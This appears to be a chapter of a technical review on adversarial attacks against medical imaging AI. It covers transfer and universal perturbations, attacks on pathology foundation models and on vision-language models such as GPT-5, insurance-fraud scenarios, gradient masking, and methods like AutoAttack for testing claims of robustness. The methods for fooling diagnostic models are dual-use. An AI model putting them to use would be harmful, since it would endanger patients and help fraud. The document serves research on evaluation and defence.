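Finlayson and his co-authors give an example for each of their three imaging tasks. A dermatologist perturbs photographs of harmless moles so that the insurer's model approves surgery. A drug company perturbs chest scans so that tumours seem to shrink during a trial. An insurer perturbs retinal photographs of patients with mild disease to avoid paying for operations. In 2019 Finlayson returned to the subject in *Science* with several co-authors.

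The dermatology example builds on the real case of a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. He did not need adversarial examples, which is a reason to doubt that such attacks will be worth the effort soon, because a fraudster can often lie about a diagnosis more easily than fool a model. The incentive to attack a model is stronger when it makes the decision and nobody checks the image. Finlayson and colleagues cite a step in that direction. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced its first approval of an image-analysis algorithm that can make a diagnosis without a clinician.

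Human checks may also fail on borderline images. Specialists often disagree about these, so a reviewer who disagrees with the model has little reason to suspect tampering. Finlayson and colleagues add that hospitals are slow to repair software. In 2013, most US hospitals still used a coding system published in 1978, although a replacement had existed since 1990.

This is evidence of motive and opportunity. Finlayson and colleagues call their scenarios hypothetical, and Bortsova and colleagues say fraudsters could use adversarial attacks in the future. The real crimes and security failures they cite involve false billing, unnecessary treatment and exposed data rather than perturbed images.

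### Building a perturbation on a different model

A clinic that submits images to an insurer would rarely have the insurer's model, so it would have to build the perturbation on a surrogate model and rely on transfer. Bortsova and colleagues measured how much transfer depends on the similarity between the surrogate and the target. They used two CNN designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, and three tasks: detecting diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, identifying 14 findings on chest X-rays, and detecting breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes on pathology slides. The attacker could not query the target and could change each pixel by up to 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 grey levels.

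The table shows the target's AUC, averaged over FGSM, PGD and the two designs. "Pre-trained" networks were trained on ImageNet photographs before medical images, while the others started from random weights.

| Surrogate and target | Retina | Chest X-ray | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pre-trained target | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, target with random start | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
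| Same design, both pre-trained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same design, both with random start | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Different designs, both pre-trained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different designs, both with random start | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Transferred attacks on retinal photographs and X-rays did much more damage when the surrogate and target were both pre-trained. On the retinal task, when the two models also had the same design, the attack completely reversed the target's ranking of the images. Finlayson and colleagues' transferred attack, which cut retinal accuracy to 0.01%, also used a pre-trained surrogate and target of the same design. When only the target was pre-trained, its retinal AUC under attack was 0.80 if the surrogate had the same design and 0.86 if the designs differed, so an attacker who guesses wrong about pre-training can lose most of the effect.

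Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pre-trained networks keep some of what they learned from photographs and therefore draw similar boundaries between diagnoses. A perturbation that pushes an image across one network's boundary is then likely to push it across another's. Identical starting weights can't be the whole cause, because the effect also appeared between networks with different architectures. On pathology slides, pre-training did not improve AUC on unperturbed images, and attacks transferred less well with it. This fits the idea that networks retain more from pre-training when it helps them, although three tasks are limited evidence for such a pattern.

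Differences in training data also weakened the attacks. Bortsova and colleagues split each training collection into two halves with no patients in common. When a surrogate of the same design trained on the other half instead of the target's half, the target's AUC under attack rose from 0.44 to 0.56 on retinal photographs, from 0.48 to 0.56 on X-rays, and from 0.41 to 0.67 on pathology slides. All these models started from random weights. When the surrogate also had a different design, the AUCs were 0.66, 0.65 and 0.74. Both halves came from the same collection, so data from a hospital with its own scanners and patients might differ more from the attacker's data.

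A hospital with few images of its own might fine-tune a public network on them. Bortsova and colleagues simulated this by training target models on a tenth as much data as the surrogate.

| Small target, different surrogate design | Retina | Chest X-ray | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, no attack | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Pre-trained, attacked | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Random start, no attack | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
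| Random start, attacked | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

On X-rays and pathology slides, the attack did little harm to either pre-trained or randomly initialized models. On retinal images, it reduced the pre-trained model's AUC from good to below chance but hardly changed the randomly initialized model's. However, the randomly initialized model's AUC was only 0.61 before the attack, so a hospital would gain nothing by choosing it for its robustness.

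Since attackers benefit when their own model resembles the target, Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers withhold details such as the architecture and the public datasets they used, while still publishing how they evaluated the system. They also suggest using fewer standard components if performance doesn't suffer much. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, doubt that secrecy is realistic. Medical images are scarce, so institutions need to collaborate and reuse public networks, and some attacks need only a model's outputs. Finlayson and colleagues expect peer review to make most architectures public anyway. Secrecy could still make an attack harder, but relying on it means assuming that nobody will guess a popular design.

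### Why extra steps can weaken transfer

PGD usually does at least as much damage as FGSM when the attacker can compute the model's gradients, but FGSM can do more when the attack is transferred from another model. In Bortsova and colleagues' tests with random starts, FGSM lowered the retinal AUC from 0.86 to 0.44, while 20 steps of PGD with the same budget lowered it only to 0.56. The two attacks produced similar AUCs on X-rays, at 0.55 and 0.57, and the same AUC on pathology slides, at 0.56.

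The earlier two-pixel example, in which FGSM ended at (1, 1) and failed while PGD reached (1, −1) and changed the diagnosis, shows how this can happen. Suppose that model is the surrogate, and the target has the same initial slopes but no curvature, so its loss is u + 0.2v. At FGSM's point the target's loss is 1.2, above the threshold of 1, so the diagnosis changes. At PGD's point the loss is only 0.8 and the diagnosis stays the same, because PGD lowered the second pixel to exploit curvature that the target lacks.

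Kurakin and colleagues found that multi-step attacks transferred somewhat less well on ImageNet. In the medical results, the size of this disadvantage depended on the task and budget. With half the budget, FGSM's lead on retinal photographs grew, with an AUC of 0.56 under FGSM and 0.72 under PGD. With three times the budget, PGD was the stronger attack on X-rays, with an AUC of 0.45 compared with 0.52 under FGSM.

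Bortsova and colleagues also shuffled each perturbation's pixels at random, which keeps the amount of noise but destroys its pattern. At 2.5 grey levels, shuffled FGSM noise left the retinal AUC at 0.85, so FGSM's advantage at that level did not come from adding more noise. At 7.5 grey levels, the shuffled noise alone lowered the AUC to 0.73.

### One pattern for many images

Computing a new perturbation for every patient requires time and access to each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. Hirano and colleagues built such patterns for skin photographs (seven classes), retinal OCT scans (four classes) and chest X-rays (two classes). Their method computes an FGSM perturbation for one training image at a time and adds it to a running total, which it keeps within a size limit.

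The table gives the share of test images whose predicted label changed. Hirano and colleagues built these patterns on Inception V3 and limited the sum of squared pixel changes.

| Images | Inception V3 | Random pattern of the same size | Average on other network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 92.2% | 14.1% | about 45% |
| Retinal OCT | 70.2% | 1.0% | about 2% |
| Chest X-ray | 81.7% | 2.4% | about 10% |

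A version of the attack that limited how much each pixel could change was similarly effective, with changes of about 10 grey levels on skin images and X-rays and 15 on OCT scans.

Many labels changed because the network gave most images the same label. The OCT network labelled most altered scans as abnormal blood-vessel growth under the retina. With four equally common classes, giving every scan one label changes about 75% of the labels, close to the measured 70.2%. On chest X-rays, giving every image one label could change only about half the labels, so the 81.7% rate means that the pattern reversed many individual diagnoses.

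An attacker can also target a specific diagnosis. Adding one pattern to skin images made Inception V3 label 94.4% of them as melanoma, compared with 12.2% for a random pattern. The fraudulent dermatologist in Finlayson and colleagues' scenario could use such a pattern, provided the insurer used the same network.

Without that knowledge, the pattern would probably fail. When Hirano and colleagues tested the OCT pattern on other network designs, it changed about as many labels as random noise, and the patterns meant to produce a chosen diagnosis had almost no effect. Transfer should have been easier in these tests, because all the networks were pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on the same medical images.

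### A fixed pattern against pathology foundation models

Wang and colleagues achieved much stronger transfer in 2026. They attacked pathology foundation models, which are large networks trained on very many slide images. Other developers use these models to turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and train a small classifier on those features. Wang and colleagues used PGD to make the features of altered images as different as possible from those of the originals, so the attacker doesn't need to know which diagnosis the final classifier makes.

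Researchers built one pattern on a foundation model called UNI2-h, using 900 image tiles and about 13 minutes on a desktop graphics card. The pattern could change each pixel by up to 20 grey levels. They then added the same pattern to tiles from different patients and measured how accurately classifiers identified nine tissue types. Accuracy fell for UNI2-h and for all six other foundation models they tested.

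| Foundation model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h, on which they built the pattern | 97.37% | 12.27% |
| Virchow2 | 97.23% | 25.52% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.42% | 48.69% |

Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. The pattern also worked on tissue collections that Wang and colleagues had not used to build it. On tumour images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, accuracy fell by 16.1 to 51.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

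Wang and colleagues attribute the strong transfer to two things the models share. All seven are vision transformers, which divide images into patches, and the pattern contains a visible grid along the patch boundaries. It also contains dark specks that resemble cell nuclei, which pathology models learn to treat as important. The specks may matter more, since the pattern also disrupted two CNNs, which don't use patches. On a set of lung and colon images, one CNN's accuracy fell from 92.75% to 46.89% and the other's from 83.14% to 20.01%.

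The same experiments show how an iterative attack can overfit its surrogate, in this case UNI2-h. Larger steps always made the pattern more harmful to UNI2-h, but its effect on the other models peaked at a middle step size. Wang and colleagues hid random parts of the pattern during optimisation and ignored gradients through the attention mechanism. Without these measures, the attack was stronger on UNI2-h and weaker on the other models. Perturbations fitted to individual tiles overfitted most, reducing accuracy to zero on those tiles but leaving it at 95.00% on new ones.

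Iterative attacks can transfer well if the attacker prevents them from fitting one model too closely. Virchow2's accuracy was 70.5% under the single-step FGSM attack and 25.5% under the fixed pattern. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra steps, because FGSM maximised the classifier's error, whereas the fixed pattern disrupted the features.

A pathologist's diagnosis usually depends on a whole slide, which contains many tiles. Wang and colleagues tested SlideChat, a system that answers questions about whole slides, with a pattern built using its own image encoder. Its accuracy in predicting oestrogen-receptor status, which guides breast cancer treatment, fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. Across all questions, accuracy fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%. That five-point drop is weak support for their conclusion that combining many tiles doesn't smooth out the attack. The system was wrong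 on almost half the questions before the attack, so the result is hard to compare with the collapse on single tiles.

Wang and colleagues also write that a transferable attack could compromise FDA-regulated products without access to the model. They tested downloadable research models, and they had trained the classifiers for most of these themselves. A commercial product built on one of these models could share the weakness, but these results don't measure how large it would be.

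### Models that answer questions about scans

Vision-language models give written answers to written questions about an image. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on 1,000 medical images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, and skin photographs. The targets included two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack used only public surrogate models and changed pixels by at most 16 grey levels, only in background areas away from the suspected disease.

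Another language model scored, from 0 to 1, how far each answer had moved toward a wrong but plausible diagnosis. The attack scored between 0.68 and 0.79 on three open models and just under 0.5 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given an altered brain MRI with a possible tumour, a model reported a normal scan. Because the scores are a model's ratings, they are not comparable with a classifier's error rate, and they may include mistakes that the models would have made without the attack.

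Ghosh and colleagues also combined the attack score with a measure of image similarity. On GPT-5, their combined score was 0.408, compared with 0.33 for an earlier attack listed in their own table. This improvement is much smaller than the near doubling they claim, which takes 0.225 as the best earlier result. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attack score rose with the perturbation budget, from 0.33 at 4 grey levels to 0.34 at 8 and 0.48 at 16. Here too, scores on the unseen models rose steadily as the number of steps increased from 100 to 300.

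Work on everyday photographs helps explain why it is difficult to transfer an attack from one model to another. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared which image regions mattered most to different models in *Grounding-Driven Attack*. They selected the top fifth of patches for each model, then divided the number of patches in both selections by the number in at least one. For CLIP, a common surrogate, and LLaVA, a vision-language model, the result was 0.112, compared with about 0.111 for two random selections. A perturbation concentrated on the regions that matter to one model may therefore miss those that matter to another.

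Zhang and colleagues improved transfer by concentrating changes on the objects that a caption describes, whereas Ghosh and colleagues avoided the diagnostic region and drew the model's attention to the background. Both report better results than earlier attacks, so neither region seems essential.

### What 8-bit storage erases

Saving an image as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds each pixel to a whole grey level, which erases changes of less than half a level. Some of the smallest perturbations in the literature therefore could not reach a model through such a file, including the 0.3/255 perturbations that almost completely defeated Ma and colleagues' chest X-ray model.

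An attacker can get around rounding by changing fewer pixels, each by a whole level. In a linear model where every pixel has equal weight, changing 30% of the pixels by one level moves the score as far as changing all of them by 0.3 of a level. If the weights differ, choosing the pixels with the steepest gradients would move it further. Rounding therefore rules out only the very smallest perturbation budgets.

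Resizing can also bring back changes of less than one level. Suppose software shrinks an X-ray from 2,048 to 224 pixels across by averaging. Each new pixel then combines about 84 old ones, and raising 25 of those by one level raises the average by 0.3. If the software keeps decimals, the model receives the full change. If it rounds, the change still affects some pixels, because averages are rarely whole numbers. An average of 120.4 rounds to 120, but with 0.3 added it rounds to 121. If the fractional parts of the averages are evenly spread, adding 0.3 raises about 30% of the new pixels by a full level.

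Resizing an image can weaken an attack that doesn't account for it. If neighbouring pixels in the full-size image change in opposite directions, averaging them during resizing cancels much of the perturbation. To avoid this, the attacker needs to know the resizing method or build a perturbation that works with several methods.

Higher bit depth gives the attacker finer control. In a 12-bit file, a change of 0.3 of an 8-bit level is almost five raw levels, so saving the file preserves it. If the software later converts the scan to 8 bits, part of the change remains, because the original values often fall between two grey levels and a small change can alter which way they round. Rounding hardly affects the transferred attacks described above, whose budgets ranged from about 2.5 to 20 grey levels.

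### What people notice

Larger perturbations survive storage and transfer better but are easier to see. Researchers often describe their perturbations as almost invisible, though they have tested this in very different ways.

| Work | Largest pixel change | How the researchers judged visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Bortsova and colleagues | about 2.5 grey levels | The first authors compared original and altered images side by side |
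| Hirano and colleagues | about 10 to 15 grey levels | Example images |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 16 grey levels, background only | Three medical interns rated altered images |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 grey levels | Example images side by side |

Bortsova and colleagues could see a subtle change on X-rays at a budget of 2.5 grey levels. Retinal and pathology images looked almost unchanged at that budget, but the noise became noticeable at higher budgets, all under 8 levels. This casts doubt on descriptions of 10 or 20 levels as nearly invisible, though noise is easier to spot when comparing two copies than when seeing only one, as a doctor would. Bortsova and colleagues call for blinded tests with medical experts.

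The interns in Ghosh and colleagues' study gave the altered images an average quality score of 3.5, compared with 3.1 and 1.5 for two earlier attacks. This is an improvement, but the scores don't measure how often a doctor would pick out an altered scan among ordinary ones.

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety under attacks of adversarial images*, by Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), five radiologists identified between 29% and 71% of altered mammograms. A generative network had changed parts of these images that matter for diagnosis, so the result doesn't show how strong faint noise must be before a radiologist can see it. Wholly fabricated X-rays are also a different test from small perturbations, which leave the anatomy unchanged, because the reader has to judge whether the anatomy itself is real.

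A doctor may defeat an attack without noticing it. Wang and colleagues point out that their pattern misleads the model but doesn't stop a pathologist from reading the tissue correctly, and a disagreement between the two could prompt a new scan. This protection works only if the pathologist judges the tissue independently, and it is weakest in borderline cases where doctors disagree with one another.

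## How should a claim of robustness be tested, and what do regulators ask for?

Robust accuracy depends on the attack as much as on the model, since a weak attack misses harmful perturbations that a stronger one would find. A convincing test therefore combines several kinds of attack, adapts them to the model and checks that each one worked properly. EU and US regulators expect manufacturers to deal with security threats, but let manufacturers choose how to test for them.

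### Why a failed attack proves little

A defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018). Trying many random perturbations is not enough to show this. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but an attacker who follows the gradient relies less on chance.

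Carlini and colleagues also advise testers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. A defence may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image, if the secret is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the model. Testers can follow this advice even if developers withhold details of their systems, as Bortsova and colleagues recommend. Secrecy may slow down a real attacker, but a robustness score that relies on it becomes worthless once the details leak.

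A mathematical proof of robustness would be stronger evidence than any number of failed attacks. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available. But they note that most methods of proof need a specially designed network, and often guarantee far less robustness than the best unproven defences appear to have. A proof also usually covers only the images tested, so it does not guarantee robustness on a new patient's scan.

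### When gradients mislead the attack

Rounding is a simple way to cause gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make a vulnerable model look robust. Suppose a hospital rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of eight grey levels before the image goes into the pneumothorax classifier. The rounding function is flat between jumps, so backpropagation through it returns an input gradient of zero, which gives PGD no direction for changing the image. Robust accuracy then looks as high as clean accuracy, but the model is still vulnerable because an attacker who moves a pixel by one level across a rounding boundary changes the model's input by eight.

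Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a defence causes by design. They describe three forms and a way around each:

- Some defences include a step with no useful slope, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real step when computing the output, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For rounding or noise removal, the approximation can simply leave the image unchanged.
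- Others change the image or network at random, so that one gradient is a poor guide to the next. The attacker averages the gradients over many random draws.
- Defences that pass an image through a long chain of computations can make gradients vanish or become enormous. The attacker rewrites the problem in different variables so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the whole chain.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six completely and one partly. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attacks could change each pixel by up to about 8 grey levels, and its original evaluation had included checks for gradient masking.

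Several warning signs can reveal a faulty white-box test.

| Warning sign | Why it should not happen |
|---|---|
| FGSM does more harm than PGD | An iterative attack can try the single step first and then improve on it |
| An attack without gradients does more harm than one with them | A white-box attacker can run both |
| Random changes fool the model where PGD fails | PGD should find a harmful perturbation at least as easily |
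| A larger budget does not cause more errors | It still permits every perturbation that the smaller budget did |
| Some images survive an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class |

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out a warning sign in the original evaluation of a defence called Sabre, which reported higher accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM. The evaluation also gave an adversarially trained comparison model only 30% accuracy at a budget of 0.3, when the correct figure was above 90%, so Sabre's advantage came partly from an incorrect baseline. According to the paper, fixing one line of code was enough to break the defence.

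The first sign applies only when the attacker uses the target's own gradients, because in a transfer test FGSM can do more harm than PGD even without masking. Athalye and colleagues also warn that their list may not catch every case of masking, so a test that shows none of the signs can still be misleading.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

An adaptive attack is a test designed with full knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that researchers rarely used such attacks on their own defences in 2017, but almost all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and still reduced the accuracy of every one to well below its published value.

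The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues looked for the one or two components that a defence depended on, and attacked the whole system with ordinary gradient descent wherever possible. In a hospital, the whole system includes the software that resizes the scan and applies the display window, since perturbations must pass through both.

They also checked whether the attack's loss was consistent, meaning that a higher loss always meant a stronger attack. An inconsistent loss can ruin a test even if the attacker maximises it perfectly. Suppose a chest X-ray model gives separate answers for 14 diseases and the tester wants to know whether an attacker can hide a pneumothorax. The average loss over all 14 diseases can rise sharply because the model falsely reports other conditions, while its pneumothorax answer stays correct. The tester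 should instead maximise the loss for pneumothorax alone.

No single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated and always need tuning to the particular defence.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, drew a different lesson from the same history of failed defences. They found that even researchers who tried to follow Carlini and colleagues' guidelines could get the evaluation wrong, and blamed the lack of a reliable test that needs no tuning. Their answer was AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings:

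1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
4. Square, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four.

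Auto-PGD adjusts its step size as it runs, starting at twice the budget. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after 22, 41 and 57 steps, then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. This lets it explore the permitted region with large steps before refining the result with smaller ones.

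The DLR loss deals with very confident models, whose cross-entropy gradients can vanish through rounding. Its untargeted form is

DLR = −(score of correct class − highest other score) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying every score by ten leaves this ratio unchanged, so a network can't gain apparent robustness just by producing larger scores.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that had no random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

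Four of the CIFAR-10 networks show why testing with one attack isn't enough. They come from Mądry, Atzmon, Xiao and Pang, each with colleagues. The perturbation budget was 8/255 or the nearly equal 0.031.

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
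| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

On the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the three gradient attacks have nearly the same effect and Square is less effective, as expected. Atzmon and colleagues' network looks almost invulnerable to cross-entropy attacks because nearly all its gradient entries round to zero. When Croce and Hein divided its scores by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, ordinary PGD became much more effective.

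Xiao and colleagues' network shows the second warning sign, since the Square attack was more effective against it than any gradient attack. The network's layers keep only their largest values and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which values the layers keep, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is of little use.

AutoAttack is now a common benchmark. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for instance, uses it on 1,024 validation images at several budgets and attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic checks and variety of attacks. Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test for new defences. This is compatible with Tramèr and colleagues' view, because a defence that passes AutoAttack may still fail against an attack designed for that defence.

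Unlike the photograph benchmarks, some medical models don't meet AutoAttack's requirements. The targeted DLR loss uses the third- and fourth-highest class scores, so it needs at least four classes and can't be used on a two-class pneumothorax model. A tester could replace DLR with the Carlini-Wagner loss, but the test would no longer be standard AutoAttack. Mouton and colleagues report AutoAttack results for chest X-rays with two classes, and such results are easier to interpret if the paper states which components ran. AutoAttack also assumes that the highest-scoring class is the model's prediction, which isn't true of models with a separate yes-or-no output for each of several diseases.

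### Raising steps, restarts and budget

A tester can check whether an attack searched well enough by making it stronger until the result stops changing. In this hypothetical example, a team tests 1,000 X-rays with a budget of 1/255 and gets the following results.

| Attack | X-rays still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 610 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 540 |
| PGD, 80 steps | 520 |
| PGD, 160 steps | 519 |
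| PGD, 160 steps from each of 10 starts | 471 |
| PGD, 160 steps from each of 20 starts | 470 |
| The same, plus Square and PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss | 430 |

The first result overstates robustness by at least 18 percentage points. Accuracy levels off at 80 steps, but restarting the attack from other points lowers it further, so the plateau showed only that the search from one starting point had converged. The team should report 43% accuracy and describe the whole procedure.

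Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether more images fail, and say that at least ten random starts have worked well in the past. White-box attacks on photographs at 8/255 generally converge within 1,000 steps, but attacks without gradients can need more than 100,000 queries. Testers should also vary the step size, because Croce and Hein found that PGD often levelled off at a poor result however many steps it had left.

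The choice of loss can matter even more than the step size. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size, left an average of 54.00% of images correctly classified across 43 networks, compared with 54.84% for the fixed step size that most often worked best. Switching Auto-PGD to the DLR loss reduced the figure to 48.53%.

The last row of the invented example counts an image as correct only if every attack fails on it. Reporting the lowest accuracy under any single attack can hide vulnerability. If two attacks each fool 60 of 100 images, and the two sets only partly overlap, together they may fool 75. Robust accuracy is then at most 25%, although accuracy under each attack alone is 40%.

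The team should then repeat the test at larger budgets and plot accuracy against ε until the attack succeeds on every image. At half the full brightness range, about 128 levels, an attacker can turn every X-ray into the same uniform grey square. The model must then give every patient the same answer, so the attack is faulty if measured accuracy is higher than that single answer would achieve.

### What an audit of chest X-ray studies found

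Medical studies have often fallen short of these standards. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers published from 2018 to 2021. All 16 used a single X-ray collection, nine tested only one network design, and nine covered only two-class tasks. Five considered an attacker without full access to the model. Fourteen used potentially strong attacks such as PGD, but with few steps and limited budgets, and only two tested strong defences.

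Ghamizi and colleagues also ran their own tests on seven networks that score 18 diseases. Six were DenseNet-121 models, each trained on a different dataset: ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, PadChest, MIMIC, RSNA, and a mixture of the first three. The seventh was a ResNet-50 trained on the same mixture. They drew 5,120 test images from each collection and ran PGD with 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 steps at budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

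Because an X-ray can show several diseases, they replaced ordinary accuracy with k-accuracy:

k-accuracy = number of diseases in both the true top k and the predicted top k ÷ k

If two of the model's three highest-scoring diseases are among the three true ones, 3-accuracy is 67%. The table gives results on ChestX-ray14 images after 25 steps at 1/255. "Own" gives the result for perturbations built on the model itself, and "transferred" gives the range for perturbations from the other five DenseNets.

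| Training data | 1-accuracy, own | 1-accuracy, transferred | 3-accuracy, own | 3-accuracy, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 13.78% | 15.66–15.81% | 21.41% | 21.59–21.75% |
| CheXpert | 1.62% | 1.31–1.38% | 6.28% | 6.09–6.41% |
| PadChest | 8.25% | 9.00–9.97% | 34.94% | 34.88–35.41% |
| MIMIC | 8.16% | 8.00–8.47% | 27.94% | 27.00–27.47% |
| RSNA | 8.09% | 7.09–7.28% | 21.16% | 26.06–27.62% |
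| Mixture | 4.78% | 2.25–2.53% | 32.12% | 36.12–36.78% |

Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that robustness varies greatly with the training data and that earlier claims of a 100% attack success rate are far from true. The ranking of models also depends on the k in k-accuracy. The ChestX-ray14 model does best on 1-accuracy. On 3-accuracy, the PadChest model does best when the attack uses the model's own gradients, but the mixture model does best under transferred attacks and on average.

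However, these results contain several warning signs. The CheXpert, RSNA and mixture models had lower 1-accuracy under every transferred attack than under their own white-box attack. Five surrogates also produced almost identical results on each target, which is surprising given how much transfer depended on training data in Bortsova and colleagues' tests. One possible explanation is that the transferred perturbations had little effect and k-accuracy was already low on clean images, but the results tables don't include the clean k-accuracy needed to check this.

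The measure itself could produce low scores. An X-ray with one disease has no second or third true label, so the calculation has to fill the rest of the true top three with absent diseases. Even a perfect model could then lose points for ranking them in a different order.

As the budget ε rose from 0.5/255 to 4/255, 3-accuracy fell from 34.56% to 13%, but 1-accuracy unexpectedly rose from 3.84% to 8.06%. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that 25 steps were too few to search the larger region. The attack may instead have scrambled the ranking, since a random order of 18 diseases gives a 1-accuracy of about 5.6%. With ε at 0.5/255, attacks of 5, 10, 25 and 50 steps gave similar results, so extra steps seemed to matter little at that budget.

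The source of the test images also mattered. Even allowing for the weaknesses of k-accuracy, a result from one collection is poor evidence about another. The ChestX-ray14 model's 1-accuracy under attack was 13.78% on ChestX-ray14 images, 34.38% on CheXpert images and 3.31% on PadChest images. Neither network design was consistently better. Among models trained on the mixture, DenseNet-121 had higher 1-accuracy on ChestX-ray14 images and ResNet-50 on PadChest images.

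Ghamizi and colleagues also proposed a measure called RISK, which gives more weight to implausible errors. In ChestX-ray14, infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) often occurs with atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), but rarely with pneumothorax. They gave each pair of diseases a weight, which is higher when the two occur together less often. They then used a targeted PGD attack to push the model's predictions for each image towards diseases that rarely occur with its original top prediction. RISK is the sum of the model's scores after the attack, each multiplied by its weight, so a lower value is better.

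The ChestX-ray14 model had the lowest RISK under all three losses, at 0.17 or 0.18, against 0.19 to 0.28 for the others. The targeted attack reduced the model's 1-accuracy to 2.69%, while an earlier untargeted attack had reduced it only to 13.78%. An untargeted attack counts any error as a success, including the targeted one, so if the settings were otherwise comparable, the untargeted attack had missed many harmful perturbations.

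RISK measures how unusual a combination of findings is, not how much an error would harm the patient. For example, reporting a clear lung in a patient with a pneumothorax is a plausible-looking but dangerous mistake. Ghamizi and colleagues recognise that treatment also matters, and suggest counting confusion between two diseases as less serious when both need similar care.

### Reporting results that a clinician can use

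Dong and colleagues note that the field still lacks a fair common measure for comparing medical defences. Sensitivity at a fixed specificity would be more useful than robust accuracy alone, which is not enough because it combines missed diseases with false alarms. To measure it, the tester chooses a decision threshold on clean images, for example one that correctly clears 90% of healthy patients, and keeps the same threshold during the attack.

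Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax and the model finds 51 of them at 90% specificity. An attacker then perturbs only those 60 patients' X-rays, and the model finds only six. Sensitivity falls from 85% to 10%, but accuracy falls only from 89.7% to 85.2%. A separate attack on the other 940 patients' X-rays would show how easily someone could create false alarms.

If a model detects several diseases, reports should give these figures for each one, since a good average can hide a complete failure on one disease. Reports should also break the figures down by age, sex, hospital and scanner, and give the number of cases in each group. If a model finds 20 of 25 sick patients in a group, its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 91%. An apparent difference between two groups of that size may be due to chance.

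### Random changes and the worst case

A hospital may care more about blurred slides and badly lit photographs than about attackers. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) measure robustness to such defects as the probability that a model still gives the correct answer after a random change drawn from a specified distribution. This probability averages over possible changes, while robust accuracy depends on the most harmful change within a budget.

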